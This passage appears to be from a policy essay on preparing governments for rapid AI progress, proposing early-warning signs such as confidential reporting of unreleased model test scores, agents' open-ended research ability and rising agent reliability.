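*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem with a thought experiment in which history after 1925 runs ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Because AI speeds up research much more than it speeds up parliaments, a better comparison may be a world in which technology moves at its usual speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help people decide faster, but governments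 can save more time by preparing before a warning sign appears. For example, they could pass a law now that takes effect when a model reaches a stated level on a test.

### Signs that outsiders could watch

Such a law needs signs that outsiders can see, and the most useful would be the abilities of unreleased models. Every three months, companies could report how their best internal system does on a fixed set of tests, when they finished training it, and who has access to it. This would reduce d without forcing them to release the model or explain how it works. It would also show whether the public record lags behind the laboratories by a few months or much longer. Companies would rightly object that the scores help competitors, but regulators could receive them in confidence, much as METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic.

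A second sign is whether agents can do open-ended research, since this would affect how fast D shrinks. Results so far are mixed. Clark describes TasteVal, which measures how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, significantly outperformed the human experts, and Clark now thinks fully self-improving AI is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. Kapoor and colleagues gave agents more open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The two results could both be right, because TasteVal fixes the research problem in advance. If later agents pass the open-ended test too, people outside the companies should expect less time between warnings.

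Rising reliability would be an early sign of change in the workplace. If agents begin to succeed every time at tasks they now complete seven times in ten, companies can stop checking the results, and adoption could speed up sharply. Surveys would detect this sooner if they asked how many hours AI works without supervision, not just whether a business uses it. Employment figures come last in Narayanan's sequence, so a government that waits for them will learn of the change after it has happened.
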